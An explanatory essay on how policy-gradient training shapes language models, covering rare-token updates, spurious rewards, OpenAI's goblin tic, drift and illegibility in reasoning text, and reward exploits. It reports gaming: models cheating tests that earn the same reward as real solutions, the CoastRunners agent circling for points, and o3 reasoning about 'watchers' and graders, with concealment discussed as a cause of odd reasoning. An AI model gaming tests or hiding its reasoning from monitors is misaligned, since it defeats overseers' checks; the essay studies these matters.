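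A random rise in a method's probability can also lead to further rises when the model has several equally good ways to get the right answer. Suppose methods A and B both give the right answer and C gives a wrong one. A and B begin at 25% each, and a few lucky samples move A to 30% and B to 20%. The average reward is still 0.5, so both methods have an advantage of +0.5, but the model now samples A more often. At a learning rate of 1, the next average update therefore raises A's logit by 0.15 and B's by 0.10. Even with no further luck, A reaches about 82% and B falls to 17% by the time 99% of answers are right.

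*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation with three equally correct tokens. GRPO gave nearly all the probability to one of them, even when all three started out equally likely. The other two became so rare that training hardly ever sampled them, and they could not recover. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that without a KL penalty, a broad class of update rules must end in such a collapse. A "voilà" that comes after the answer is settled doesn't reinforce itself in this way, because C is no longer among the options, so its frequency only drifts.

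### Large updates from rare tokens

Luck matters most for improbable tokens. By Li's formula, if the learning rate and advantage are both 1, sampling a token with a probability of 1% raises its logit by 0.99, while sampling one at 99% raises it by 0.01. If these are the only two tokens, rewarding the rare one once raises its probability from 1% to 6.8%, while rewarding the common one raises its probability from 99% to 99.02%.

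*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the gradient for all of a model's weights follows roughly the same rule. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured the gradient from different groups of tokens separately. Compared with the gradient from all tokens together, the gradient from tokens with a probability below 20% was about four times as large, and the gradient from tokens above 80% was half as large.

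With unlimited samples, a rare token that has no effect on reward would not be reinforced, because its rewards and penalties would balance. In a finite batch, one chance appearance in a correct answer can increase its probability several-fold.

*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes late collapses in training to about 0.01% of all tokens. These are rare tokens in correct answers, at points where the model was otherwise confident. An unlikely token at such a point is probably a sampling accident, whereas one sampled when the model is uncertain may be a reasonable alternative. The update is also larger at confident points. In the example above, the reward would raise the rare token's probability to only 2.6% if the remaining 99% were spread thinly over many tokens.

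The method ignores these tokens during updates. On Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, it kept training steadier and improved average results on six mathematics benchmarks over three other methods. The improvement was 11.49% with untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1, but 3.73% at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. This difference suggests that much of the damage was in unlikely tokens that truncation discards.

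However, when Liu and colleagues ignored every rare token in correct answers, the model's choices became too predictable and its performance fell. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that excluding low-probability tokens impairs learning. Huang, Xu and colleagues, in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, attribute plateaus to the gradual loss of useful rare tokens.

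Training can be sensitive to the balance between rare and common tokens. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) gave 20% more weight to tokens with a probability below 10%, in a model that uses only part of its network for each token. This started a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed by the program that generates text and those computed by the program that trains the model on it. Reducing the weight of rare tokens could cause the same problem.

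### Gains for tokens that nobody sampled

Every update also moves the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't sample. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, give the change for such a token, to a first approximation, as

$$\Delta p_i = \eta\,A\,p_i\,(C - p_s - p_i)$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of the sampled token, $p_i$ that of the other token, and $C$ the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The table applies one update with a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of +1 or −1 to a choice between four tokens.

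| Before | After rewarding the 1% token | After penalising the 1% token | After penalising the 70% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.8% | 71.2% | 69.0% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| 9% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 1.16% | 0.86% | 1.02% |

Rewarding the 1% token also raises the probabilities of the 20% and 9% tokens, which the model didn't sample. Penalising the 1% token lowers those probabilities, and the 70% token gains what the other tokens lose. *SPS* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect. As in the 7 × 8 example, the most likely unsampled option gets the largest logit increase. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves this for GRPO's penalties. Penalising the 70% token raises the probabilities of all the others, including the rarest. A token can therefore become more common without appearing in a scored completion.

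YSS and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of update at a time to see the effect of each. Rewarding likely tokens was stable but soon stopped helping. Rewarding unlikely tokens, or penalising likely ones, led to increasingly random text and falling rewards. Penalising unlikely tokens often helped at first, but the text eventually became repetitive or generic. Training can therefore produce gibberish or endless repetition even when the reward doesn't measure either.

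Penalising a wrong answer can also make right answers less likely, because the two often share many steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how a single GRPO update for each question changed the probability of the right answers in the group. For some questions, that probability fell or barely rose. The wrong answers to these questions were usually almost right, or right but in the wrong format.

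Results are mixed on whether removing all penalties solves the problem. In Deng and colleagues' tests, removing them raised the probability of right answers more than keeping them did, but training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without them lowered its average performance by 1.3%. YSS and colleagues also trained only on completions with positive advantages, and their method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

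### Random rewards that raised test scores

Useful features can spread by luck, just as useless ones can. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
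|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers may work because many of them were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced largely correct reasoning. A reward assigned by coin toss isn't correlated with anything in the completion. Its average advantage is zero for every completion, so in a plain policy gradient any change to the model would come from chance.

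The training mostly amplified the model's existing habit of writing code in its answers. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained Python code. The model wrote both the code and its supposed output as text, without executing anything. About 61% of these answers were right, against 28% of those without code. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Llama models had no such habit. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, against 40% of those without code. Spurious rewards almost never improved models in these two families.

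If answers with code and answers in plain language each stayed as accurate as before, the rise in the share of answers using code from 65% to 95.6% would explain only about 10 of the 21 points gained. Shao and colleagues mention reduced repetition as another easily amplified habit. They also found that the model was very sensitive to its prompt. Making it begin its answer with a sentence about solving the problem in Python added 15 points without any training, and even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score substantially.

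The proposed cause is clipping. Once a token's probability has risen 20% above its value at the start of the batch, clipping ignores updates that would raise it further. It does the same for decreases after a 20% fall. A token with a probability of 2% can reach both limits, at 2.4% and 1.6%. A token at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping can only block decreases, which pushes its probability up. On average, this favours the tokens the model already tends to choose.

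Runs without clipping showed no reliable improvement, as this explanation predicts. But two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which may also have limited improvement. The third way was to switch clipping off, and its results varied greatly between random seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that noisy updates accidentally reinforced useful patterns in those runs.

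### What later work made of the result

The revised 2026 abstract attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping and says that they "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the comparison used to measure the gains. They argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat the model before fine-tuning when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

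Others suspect that the model had memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that spurious rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. The gains in *Spurious Rewards* also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models.

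Neither clipping nor memorisation seems to be the full explanation. Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping bias is too weak to be a useful learning signal, although it makes a model's choices more predictable. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another model from Qwen's developers. They attribute the gains to stronger models producing fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by mistake.

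*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. It used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more specialised data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

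| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average change, in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both versions learned from the same sampled answers, so answer quality can't explain why the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it didn't yet use reliably, which almost any disturbance might bring out. The large gap between the average and the best run is what chance reinforcement would produce. The positive averages are weaker evidence that random rewards push in a useful direction, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5.

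Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. A model that initially scored 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model had no questions to learn answers from, so training presumably reinforced a general way of responding to mathematics prompts.

### The goblins

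A reward can also spread a useless habit even when chance plays no part. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often, mostly in metaphors. The pattern first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

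Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it.

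Investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but words such as "goblin" also spread to responses without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Shared weights would have this effect, because the same increase in a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by about the same factor whether it starts at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The Nerdy responses would still mention goblins far more often.

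OpenAI also describes a loop through supervised training. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and the model produces it more often. Some of these outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more common. Training on the model's outputs without selection would only preserve the tic, so the loop needs some selection that favours it, which the reward could provide. Once the words are in the training data, the model can also keep using them after the reward is removed. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

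In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to suppress it.

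In this case the reward did favour the feature, though this was not apparent. Chance is unlikely to explain a preference that appears in three quarters of the datasets. Correlation is harder to rule out, because the audit compared different outputs, and those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same output and scoring it again would show whether the word itself raised the score. Outside the Nerdy prompt, the word earned nothing from this reward and spread only because training on one kind of prompt affected behaviour on others.

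The pretraining data already contained the word "goblin", since fairy tales and fantasy novels are full of goblins. Only the frequency of the word and its use in answers about ordinary subjects were new. A single goblin in an answer looked harmless, so the change was visible only across many responses. Odd words can spread even more easily in reasoning text that the reward function does not score, because such text can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward, as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves.

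## Why reasoning text drifts away from ordinary language

Some reasoning models write text that people struggle to follow, and discussions of the problem often lump several patterns together. Language drift is a gradual departure, during training, from the way people use words. Shorthand, language mixing and looping can look similar:

| Pattern | Invented example | What a reader needs to follow it |
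|---|---|---|
| Language drift | "Now lantern the sum", meaning "check the sum again" | Many other uses of "lantern", to work out its new meaning |
| Shorthand | "chk sum, n=3 fails" | The missing words and letters |
| Language mixing | "so x is al menos 4" | A dictionary |
| Looping | "check check check check" | Nothing, because the repeats add no content |

A single legibility score may not show which pattern is present. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a legibility scale from 0 to 4, where reasoning in a different language from the prompt gets 0, the same as gibberish. A second scale measures whether the text contains every necessary step once an expert has translated or decoded it. Fluent Chinese reasoning about an English question could therefore get the lowest score on the first scale and the highest on the second.

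### Agents that learned by talking to each other

Researchers observed drift years before reasoning models existed, in pairs of small networks that had to communicate. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The networks first imitated 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against each other with REINFORCE, rewarded for the value of the items they won. When both negotiators kept learning, their messages diverged from human language.

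To limit drift from human language, Lewis and colleagues froze one negotiator and gave the other a supervised update on human dialogues after every four policy-gradient updates. The second negotiator's perplexity on human messages still rose from 5.47 to 5.86, meaning it predicted them slightly less well than before. They note that this may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

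In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift more directly. One network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

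| What training changed | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with added rewards for fluent English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without the added rewards, the English became repetitive, with phrases such as "table table table". One model also came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contained "child", although no training example connected the two words. Rewarding fluent English made such substitutions less common, and Lee and colleagues saw none once the message also had to match the picture. The drift did little to improve the German, since about three quarters of the improvement came from training only the second network. Both ways of limiting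 the drift improved the German further.

A message can also be fluent and true but have a private meaning. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a game in which a speaker network describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener network has to pick it. In one version, the speaker could only choose among captions people had written. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener network still picked the right one. When training also adjusted how both networks processed images, the listener network's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' success rate fell from 92% to 88%.

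The same experiments tested a KL penalty. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model, and before reward training, people using its captions picked the right scene 78% of the time. Reward training without a penalty reduced this to 62% and produced captions such as "it is camping camping". With a penalty, the captions were mostly grammatical, but people picked the right scene only 69% of the time.

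Later papers reduced drift in other ways. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) proved in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* that training on many tasks at once eliminates changes of meaning in a family of simple signalling games, and found that it reduced them in a more complex strategy game. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) started from a model trained on human text and alternated task training with imitation, which improved both the language and the task results.

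### A reasoning model reads its own text

A reasoning model generates each new word from the text it has already written. A training update can change both how the model uses a word and how it responds to that word later, so the word could develop a meaning specific to that model, even without a second model to communicate with.

Suppose a problem can be solved only by rechecking a step. After writing "check", the model rechecks 90% of the time. It can also write "lantern", which it does with probability $w$, and it then rechecks with probability $r$. Its average reward is $wr + 0.9(1-w)$, and the gradients for the logits behind $w$ and $r$ are

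$$w(1-w)(r-0.9) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w\,r(1-r)$$

With $w$ at 1% and $r$ at 30%, these are about −0.006 and +0.002. The model becomes better at rechecking after "lantern" but writes the word less often, so the new meaning will probably disappear before it becomes useful, which gives words that already work an advantage.

That advantage disappears if both words work equally well. At $r = 0.9$, the first gradient is zero, and "lantern" can spread by luck, as "voilà" could in the earlier example. The new word could also spread because it saves tokens under a length limit, or because the task is unfamiliar and the model has no established word that works well. Luck would produce different odd words in different runs, while a useful abbreviation should recur across runs.

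### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to a base model trained on several languages, especially those two. DeepSeek also saw it in later training, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

DeepSeek began training R1 on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. An English answer with a tenth of its words in Chinese scores 0.1 less than one entirely in English. GRPO can amplify this small difference when it normalizes rewards within a group. If every answer in a group is correct, and half score 0.9 for language while the other half score 1, the advantages are −1 and +1.

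Rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly reduced its accuracy, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. This may mean that switching languages helped the model reason, but any second reward could also divert some of the training from accuracy. Rewarding a feature irrelevant to reasoning, such as the share of words with an even number of letters, would help separate the two explanations.

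Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards a single language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that under GRPO, reasoning in other languages reverts to the language that dominated pretraining, and that performance in languages with little training data deteriorates badly.

Language mixing has also appeared in newer models. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the evaluation company Apollo Research found non-Latin script in 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. A bilingual reader could follow many of these substitutions, so they are weak evidence that the words had taken on new meanings.

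### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote much stranger reasoning text, which contains phrases such as "vantage illusions parted" and sometimes repeats "disclaim", "overshadow" or "illusions" many times. Schoen and colleagues measured this vocabulary in their 2025 paper on training models not to scheme. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does when the model was answering science questions, and 6,943 times as often in alignment tests. At the higher rate, a word that people write once in a million words would appear about once in 120.

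A word's frequency alone doesn't show whether its meaning has changed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI examined how o3's use of particular words changed during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more common and increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model rather than to something in the task. The researchers had to read a lot of text to notice this, because these words look much less odd than "disclaim" or "illusions".

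The model's more frequent use of "watchers" is only moderate evidence that the word's meaning changed. The model was also reasoning more about grading and oversight, so it would have used the word more often even in its ordinary sense of people who watch. "Redwood" is a clearer case, because the model applied the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. In five sets of alignment tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

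Odd phrasing also appears in text meant for users. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller mention a program that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The original phrasing could be drift, but nobody has shown that outcome rewards caused it.

### A legibility study and its rerun

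Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared the reasoning of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models reasoned less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way.

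The results for R1 depended on the company running the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), by the blogger nostalgebrist, repeated the R1 test with the same code and 100 science questions but used a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No completion scored above 5, whereas about a fifth had scored 7 or more in the original data. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on questions where the original reasoning had been least legible.

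A faulty installation of R1 would explain both the gibberish and the lower accuracy. Jose accepted that such faults had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. The rerun covered only R1, so the legibility of R1-Zero and QwQ remains uncertain, but their original scores are now harder to trust.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful. Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, but it also left the models with less reasoning to work from, so some of the loss might have occurred even if the missing text had been filler. Jose still thinks the models may have made some use of the illegible text. The rerun suggests that R1 does at least as well with readable reasoning.

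### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller offer a mathematical argument that outcome rewards allow drift. They define a model's drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. They treat a training run as any sequence of models in which the training objective never gets worse, and prove three results:

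1. With an outcome reward, drift has no upper limit, whatever the starting model.
2. With supervised training, drift has a finite limit that depends on the starting model and the data.
3. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward.

The definition averages over what people write, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over what the policy writes. Drift therefore mainly measures how far a model has stopped producing the completions people write, and depends little on what the model writes instead. A model that writes exactly like people half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only 0.69 nats. Now suppose that people use two clear solutions equally often, but another model nearly always gives the first and gives the second only once in a million completions. Its drift is 6.2 nats, about nine times as much, although everything it writes is readable.

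In the proof of the first theorem, the model increasingly produces the reasoning that people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Reward rises, and drift grows without limit. But the proof would also work with the clearest English solution, because concentrating on any one completion makes all the others vanishingly rare. The theorem doesn't imply that the wording will become strange, although it does capture the fact that an outcome reward doesn't restrict wording.

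The second theorem is similarly weak as a guarantee of readable text. It assumes that the supervised data give every possible completion some probability, however small. If people write some completion a billion times as often as it occurs in the data, the proof's limit on drift is at least about a billion nats. Supervised training can also teach gibberish directly. If 99% of the examples were gibberish and the rest were ordinary human text, a model that learned them perfectly would have a drift of only 4.6 nats.

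The third theorem depends on certainty about the *answer*. The best possible policy never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so its drift is infinite. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 10% of the time and a model mostly repeats their correct solutions, in the same proportions. If the model makes one error in a thousand completions, its drift is about 5.9 nats. At one error in a million, the drift roughly doubles to 12.1 nats, even though every completion is still something a person might have written.

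Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the third theorem could come from the answers. They argue that the reasoning must still have changed its meaning if a model gives right answers after reasoning that would lead people to wrong ones. This would be true if the model kept writing flawed human reasoning, but it could instead write more of the sound reasoning that people occasionally produce, without any change in meaning.

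Sullivan and Koller point out that the theorem also doesn't establish how much reward a developer would lose by limiting drift. They cite R1's language reward, which slightly reduced accuracy, as consistent with their result. Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect: keeping the English fluent improved the German. Both findings are compatible with the theorem because it concerns the best achievable policy, while a constraint can help a real run find a better policy than it otherwise would.

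### Drift in three small models

Sullivan and Koller tested the more specific idea that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. They trained three small models, which had only been pretrained, on grade-school mathematics problems. Each model had five runs of supervised training and five with DAPO, the GRPO variant.

To measure legibility, they cut each solution off at ten points. Three other small models then predicted the final answer from each partial solution without being given the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The last two columns give the difference in legibility between the two kinds of training, measured as the area between their curves. A negative number means solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

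| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Before training, the models often answered the question and then went on to invent new questions. The first column therefore counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, and its solutions stayed about as legible as after supervised training. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their solutions were less legible. Sullivan and Koller predicted this pattern, but with only three models, it could also reflect other differences between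 model families.

The published examples also look much less strange than o3's text. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote formulaic sentences such as "The number of Siobhan's jewels is 23." It also made mistakes, such as writing "2 - 25 = 23" and confusing the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Most of this is easy to read. Some solutions begin by restating numbers from the question, so a partial solution may contain less of the calculation and make the answer harder to guess. The supervised models had also learned a style that the guessing models had probably seen before. The legibility measure therefore reflects the order of information and the familiarity of the style as well as changes in wording.

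In a second test, models from other runs of the same kind did the guessing. Llama and Gemma models guessed less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09, while Qwen models guessed better, with a difference of +0.56. Sullivan and Koller infer that Llama and Gemma developed different habits in each run. Accuracy is unlikely to fully explain the results. The better guessers were also the more accurate models in all three families, but the differences had the same signs when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of similar accuracy.

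### What causes the strange text

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards produce strange reasoning by default. 1a3orn lists several possible causes, including a more efficient private language, useless by-products of rewarding success, filler that helps a model abandon a failed approach, and deliberate concealment. One test is to remove the strange words, which should greatly reduce accuracy if the model reasons with them and hardly affect it if they are by-products. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a model that has learned to produce such words may do worse without them just because the remaining text is unfamiliar.

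Deliberate concealment probably doesn't explain o3's vocabulary. The model overused "marinade" slightly more on science questions than in alignment tests, where hiding its reasoning would have been more useful.

Those who see drift as the default point out that an outcome reward does not require words to keep their human meanings. R1-Zero began to mix languages under such a reward, and o3's unusual use of "Redwood" developed before safety training. A reader commenting on 1a3orn's essay quotes a more direct account from Meta's report on CWM, a coding model. Gibberish usually earned low rewards and became rarer early in training, but it could become more common later if some completions containing it succeeded. A rare token would spread the same way if it appeared in a completion that succeeded by luck.

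The main objection is that many other reasoning models, including some more capable than o3, write fairly ordinary prose. On this view, o3 started reinforcement learning with poor reasoning text or had a fault in its training, and a better start would have kept its reasoning readable. Policy-gradient training tends to stay close to its starting point, which supports this explanation. The rerun of the R1 test also supports it, because it removes one of the most striking examples of gibberish in another developer's model.

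Models with readable reasoning are poor evidence of what outcome rewards do by default, because developers often train the reasoning text in other ways. R1's training included supervised examples and a language reward. Anthropic has said that it stopped directly rewarding the reasoning text with Claude 4.5, but it still began these newer models' training with reasoning from earlier ones. Some reasoning text also reached the graders by accident during the training of several Claude models. The reasoning of all these models could therefore be readable because they started from readable examples, because rewards affected the wording, or both. A cleaner test would train copies of one model with the same outcome reward, starting some from clear reasoning and others from odd reasoning, with nothing else in training affecting the wording.

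Strange words could persist from one model to the next because the newer model learns from the older one's reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an excerpt of GPT-5's reasoning that contains the phrase "Ear illusions", which resembles o3's vocabulary. If OpenAI used o3's reasoning to begin training GPT-5, the newer model could have copied the habit. Models readily copy wording from training data, as they did with "wait", and supervised data also helped to preserve the goblins. If separate runs develop their own habits, copying is also a more likely source of shared odd vocabulary than two independent runs. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained GPT-5 on o3's reasoning, and a shared base model or shared training tasks could have the same effect. Copying also would not explain how the first model acquired the words.

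Later safety training may have caused o3's loops, the long runs of repeated words in the finished model's reasoning. Excerpts that OpenAI published from before this stage already contain "parted", "vantage" and "Myself" in odd places, but no loops. The safety training reportedly included supervised examples of reasoning, so in this case supervised training may have made the text less readable. The evidence is limited, because the excerpts are few and OpenAI shortened them. Counting loops in both versions of o3 on the same prompts would show how much safety training contributed, but only OpenAI has access to the earlier version.

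## New solutions and reward exploits that no example demonstrated

Policy-gradient training can lead a model to write a faster program than any person has written, or to cheat on the tests that check its programs. In both cases, the update makes rare completions more probable if they score well, whatever the reason for the score.

Suppose a coding model can pass a set of tests either by solving the task or by using an exploit that satisfies the tests without solving it. The exploit appears in one completion out of a thousand on every task, while the chance of a real solution depends on the task's difficulty:

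| | Real solution | Exploit | Share of passing completions that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Hard task | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99% |

Real solutions and cheating earn the same reward, so training reinforces mostly real solutions on the easy task and mostly cheating on the hard one. Because all tasks share one set of weights, cheating that starts on hard tasks can spread to easy ones.

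### Move 37 and the racing boat

The best-known surprising result of reinforcement learning is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaGo won the match, held in March 2016, four games to one. Google put the chance that a human would have played move 37 at 1 in 10,000.

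That estimate came from a network trained to predict human moves. When the move was played, 325 of the board's 361 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked the same point about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate was about 30 times lower than that, which means that human players had a strong tendency to avoid such a move.

AlphaGo chose move 37 by searching through possible continuations, so the move wasn't the product of policy-gradient training alone. One network suggested moves and another estimated who would win. Reinforcement learning produced the self-play games that taught the second network which positions were good. Commentators also recognised the move as a shoulder hit, a standard type of move that was improbable only in that position. Google gives the same figure of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so a person could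 also find a move that was very unlikely judging by human games.

The standard example of an unwanted result comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned points for hitting targets but none for finishing the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players. Each target earned points on its own, so the agent could improve the loop gradually.

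The agent learned from the game's score, not from human examples. Circling would presumably be very rare in recordings of people playing, because most people try to finish the race. OpenAI suggests that an agent trained to imitate people would have finished it too. This is plausible if the agent is trained only to imitate. But if the developers then trained it on the same game score, circling would still score more points than racing, and the agent would only take longer to discover it.

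AlphaGo's developers rewarded it for winning, which was what they wanted it to do. OpenAI's developers wanted their agent to finish the race but rewarded it for its score, wrongly assuming that a high score would mean finishing.

### Training a language model on one problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used policy gradients to look for record-breaking solutions to single problems. Its method, TTT-Discover, starts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to reason. The model writes programs, and a checker scores them, for example by speed. A run has 50 updates with 512 completions each, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500. The run aims to find one excellent solution, so the average quality of the model's answers doesn't matter.

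Ordinary training would start every completion from the same prompt. TTT-Discover keeps an archive of earlier solutions and gives the model one of them to improve. It favours solutions that scored well or led to others that did, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It also replaces the average reward with

$$J = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\kappa R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\kappa$ is a positive number. Apart from a KL penalty, each completion's advantage is then

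$$A = \frac{e^{\kappa R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\kappa R}\right]} - 1$$

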